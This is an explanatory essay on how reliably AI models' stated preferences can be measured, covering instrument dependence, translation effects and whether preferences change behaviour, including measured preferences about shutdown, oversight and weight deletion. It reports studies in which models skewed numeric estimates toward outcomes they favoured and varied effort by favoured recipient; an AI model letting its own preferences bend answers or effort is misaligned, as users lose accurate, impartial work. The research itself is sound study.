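*Generalisability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much of a score would stay the same if it were measured differently. Researchers use it mostly in educational testing. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, scores vary with the student, the writing task and the rater. An analyst who knows how much each of these contributes to the variation can predict how consistent the scores would be with other tasks and raters.

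The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose that a forced-choice questionnaire puts model A's liking for some outcome 0.6 above model B's, while a second instrument puts it 0.2 below. The average gap of 0.2 is the part attributable to the models themselves. Each instrument's result differs from that average by 0.4 because of how the particular models and instrument combine. An instrument may also raise every model's measured liking for an outcome by the same amount, which can change the ranking of outcomes but not the differences between models.

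Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that concern a model's own situation, such as shutdown, human oversight and memory across conversations. He used five instruments and repeated every measurement five times:

- a forced choice between two described states, with the prompt by Mazeika and colleagues
- a points game in which one option carries a numbered level of the outcome, scored by the level at which the model stops taking the points
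- the same game with the levels described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a request that the model predict its own forthcoming choice

For the five models with complete scores, the variation divides as follows.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, across all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
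| Instrument and outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Apart from noise, models differ only in the "model and outcome" and "model, instrument and outcome" rows. The latter, which is instrument-specific, makes up 87.6 percent of their sum (0.1963/(0.0279 + 0.1963)).

That share would be above zero even if the instrument made no difference, because some instruments are noisier than others. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one set of preferences that drove all five instruments. The share averaged 27.8 percent, was below 36.5 percent in 95 percent of the simulations, and never exceeded 44.2 percent, so unequal noise is very unlikely to explain the real figure.

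### Why a reliable comparison would take about 38 instruments

The *generalisability coefficient* is the proportion of the variance in measured differences between models that would carry over to a new set of instruments and repeats. Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument-specific variance by 5, and averaging over 25 measurements divides the noise by 25:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

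The ratio of signal to error is 0.348/0.652, and it grows in proportion to the number of instruments. A coefficient of 0.80, a common requirement for decisions about individual cases, needs a ratio of 0.80/0.20. The number of instruments required is therefore

5 × (0.80/0.20) × (0.652/0.348) ≈ 37.5.

Doubling the number of repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient much less (to 0.378) than doubling the number of instruments does (to 0.516).

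The figure of 38 instruments is very rough. If the errors are normally distributed, the published variances give a 95 percent interval for the coefficient of about 0.04 to 0.58, so the number needed could be as low as 15 or as high as several hundred. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similarly uncertain coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. It used safety scores for five models, tested on four benchmarks with four kinds of surrounding software.

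The coefficient is also low partly because the models are similar. Averaged over instruments, the five models' outcome rankings correlate at between 0.62 and 0.95, which leaves little difference between models to detect. For estimating how one model ranks the outcomes, the preferences it shares with other models also count as signal. Using the same variances, the coefficient for that ranking is about 0.65 with five instruments and 0.27 with one. It is therefore safer to claim that a model prefers oversight to shutdown than that it has this preference more strongly than another model, though a single instrument is not enough to support either claim.

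### Limits of the study

Hung did the work in a short research sprint and collected all 11,528 responses in 102 minutes. The analysis needs a score for every combination, so he excluded three models. Hermes 3 hit the output limit on about a third of its responses, Llama 3.1 70B lacked some scores, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4 percent of the scored questions. Claude also gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every item that Hung could score. The 87.6 percent figure therefore excludes these three models, and results for models that answer less readily might depend even more on the instrument.

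The scores were in different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument to the same mean and spread. As with ipsative scores, the results then can't show whether one model accepts all 15 outcomes more readily than another. Standardising can also magnify noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answer "zero" to 96 percent of the exchange-rate questions, yet its few other answers count as much as a clear ranking would. The added noise probably inflates the instrument's share somewhat, but it cannot be the main cause, because the share stays above 78 percent whichever single model or instrument Hung removes.

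A harder problem is that the instruments may measure different things. Rankings from the forced choices correlate at 0.99 with rankings from the self-predictions and at 0.86 between the two points games, but at only 0.01 between the forced choices and the numbered game. The points game tells the model to collect as many points as possible, so its score may depend on how strictly a model follows instructions. A person's answers to "which would you rather have?" and "what would you give up for it?" can also differ without either being wrong. Low agreement then means that one score should not stand for both patterns. (The forced choices correlate at −0.29 with the verbal game, but Hung had to write part of that game's wording himself and cannot fully exclude an error in its direction.)

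Dependence on the instrument also varies by outcome. The coefficient is 0.894 for human oversight and 0.769 for receiving criticism, but zero for memory, loss of computing power, deletion of the model's weights and leaving a distressing conversation. A zero may occur because all the models hold the same preference, leaving no differences to measure, so it does not mean that they are indifferent. Each coefficient is based on only five models, so the order of the outcomes is uncertain.

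### Comparing two versions with one unchanged instrument

An auditor does not need 38 instruments to find out whether an old and a new version answer one questionnaire differently. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), on automated essay scoring, notes that when an analyst treats a condition as fixed, the variation specific to it counts as signal instead of error. With Hung's variances, the same data from one instrument give very different coefficients depending on whether the instrument is treated as fixed.

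| Repeats | Differences between models on this instrument | Differences between models on any similar instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

Extra repeats help measure how models differ on one instrument, but are of almost no use for predicting how they differ on others. Even when measured without noise, a gap of one unit between two models on one instrument predicts a gap of only about 0.12 units on another.

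Hung's result therefore does not undermine linked comparisons that use identical items, but it limits the conclusions they support. They can provide good evidence that version B is to the right of version A on these forced choices without establishing that version B is more right-wing in general. Two successive versions may also differ less than five models from different developers do, which would lower the coefficients in the middle column. An unchanged questionnaire can also record a difference when the new version has the same preferences but handles single-letter answers differently, perhaps because it has lost a position lock.

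### The same questionnaire in three languages

A translated questionnaire can also behave like a different instrument, as GPT-3.5's Political Compass scores in English and French showed. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the test. Each model answered all 62 statements four times in each language, with every statement in a separate request. The table gives the economic scores, where lower numbers are further left.

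| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All five models are on the economic left in every language, so the broad description holds, but the measured change between versions depends on the language. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the economic score moves left by 0.06 in English, 2.3 in Spanish and 6.6 in French, so an auditor would report almost no change in English and a large one in French.

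The order of the models changes too. Mistral Large is the furthest right of the five in English and the furthest left in Spanish. Four or five of the ten pairs of models reverse order between English and another language, depending on the language and axis. Some of these reversals mean little because the two models scored almost the same in English. On the social axis, for instance, GPT-4o and Mistral Large differ by only 0.064 in English.

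Across the five models, the average shift between English and Spanish is 0.80 on the economic axis and 0.86 on the social axis, about a tenth of the range of scores in the study. GPT-3.5's scores shift the most, while Qwen 2.5's hardly change.

Poor translation could explain such shifts, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with independent machine translations. Of the 13 shifts that had been robust to the choice of items, 12 kept their direction and stayed robust. Rewording the statements within each language had more effect. GPT-3.5's economic shift between English and Spanish fell from 2.1 to almost zero, while its shift between English and French fell from 4.8 to 2.6. A second questionnaire, from IDRlabs, also produced differences between languages, but for different models and sometimes in the opposite direction. Language clearly affects the scores, but an auditor could not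 use a fixed correction to convert French scores to English ones.

Other instruments may be less sensitive. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber, Ceron and Padó that found very few significant differences across five Western European languages in models' responses to 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires. That study kept only the six of 15 models that passed its robustness checks, so it may have removed the models most likely to shift.

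### Offering models what they prefer

All questionnaires ask a model to state or choose something, and a preference might appear in every one without affecting what the model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model writes better when success would bring about an outcome it prefers.

One study fitted Thurstonian utilities to forced choices by seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes covered four subjects: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting US policies. Each model had a separate ranking for each subject, containing 136 to 168 outcomes. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 89 percent for every combination of model and subject.

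Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which was from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the promised outcome, and the majority decided the winner.

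Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the writing could improve and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | Wins for the side named first, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome against a children's hospital project | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Appeal to try hard against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
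| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility did not produce reliably larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not help either. The interval includes effects of up to 3.6 points above an even split, compared with 26.8 points for the appeal to try hard.

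### What the null result counts against

The utilities remain a good summary of the choices they came from, but the result counts against the assumption that a model will work harder for an outcome it would choose. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation, and their case is strong for writing quality.

The evidence is weaker for behaviour in general, partly because the successful comparisons differ from the failed one. An appeal to try hard is an instruction, which models are trained to follow, so its effect shows that the writing could improve, but not that any promised reward could improve it. The harmful outcomes are a better comparison because they affected the writing through the promised consequence. However, the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, so the worse writing may have been a mild form of refusal.

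The low-utility outcomes were often good. The utilities have no natural zero, so an outcome in the bottom third is not necessarily bad. Saving one person ranks below saving a thousand, for example, but a model has no reason to sabotage an essay that would save one person. The policies are a fairer test because the lowest-ranked ones include a total ban on abortion, which a model might plausibly try to prevent. But larger utility gaps did not reliably improve the writing for policies either.

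Preferences do appear in behaviour when the task leaves the model something to decide. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who could not decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. For GPT, Gemini and some Claude models, the picks correlated with the stated preferences. In another test, the user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Most models' estimates shifted towards that side. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is closer to the effect that Zhou and Ackerman looked for and did not find.

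The contrast suggests that a preference is more likely to affect a judgement call than the quality of a piece of writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite a similar result from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

Preferences estimated from a questionnaire may not predict behaviour, even in a task that consists entirely of choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three open-weight models 15 tests of generosity and environmental concern, ten established and five new. The models then played three games in which each player could gain at the expense of the other player or the environment. The models gave the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but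 almost no weight in the games. In every game, they earned more than the utilities fitted to the tests predicted.

Choice models fitted to one game still helped to predict play in the others, so the behaviour had a consistent pattern that the tests did not capture. The tests were more accurate when Abels and colleagues told the models what to value. Across 23 assigned profiles, the estimates correlated with the instructions at 0.83 in the tests and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. An instrument can therefore detect large, deliberate differences between actors and still poorly predict how a model behaves by default.

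### Checks to run before claiming a wider change

An auditor who finds a shift between versions A and B can test how far it extends by adding a second instrument. The second instrument should use a different format, because Hung's forced choices and self-predictions agreed so closely that each added little to the other. The auditor measures the change from A to B on each outcome with both instruments, then correlates the two sets of changes. Fifteen outcomes are too few, because the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.27. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 four times out of five takes about 85 outcomes. Running both instruments in a second language would show whether the change is confined to one language.

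Held-out choices test whether the fitted utilities predict answers that weren't used to estimate them. To compare versions A and B, the auditor should predict B's held-out choices twice, once from B's utilities and once from A's. If A's utilities predict them just as well, there is little evidence that the preferences changed. Leaving out random pairs is an easy test when each option also appears in many other pairs. Abels and colleagues used a harder test, leaving out a whole instrument and predicting its choices from the rest.

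For the behavioural task, the auditor should write down the prediction before collecting any data. If B's utilities favour buses over tax cuts more strongly than A's did, the auditor might predict that B will recommend the bus plan more often than A when drafting advice for a city council. The auditor should also state in advance the smallest difference that would matter, how to treat refusals and ties, and which other change to the prompt should affect the result if the task works. Hung committed his rules to the project's files before the main run, including one that required him to report a null result if the instrument's share fell within the simulated range. Registering the rules publicly would give stronger evidence that nobody changed them later.

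The task also has to include enough comparisons for a null result to be informative. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a win rate of 55 percent rather than 50, the auditor needs about 780 comparisons that don't end in ties. More than half of Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes ended in ties, and at that rate the auditor would need about 1,700 comparisons in total. If the predicted difference does not appear in a test of that size, the auditor should report the shift as a change in answers to the questionnaire.
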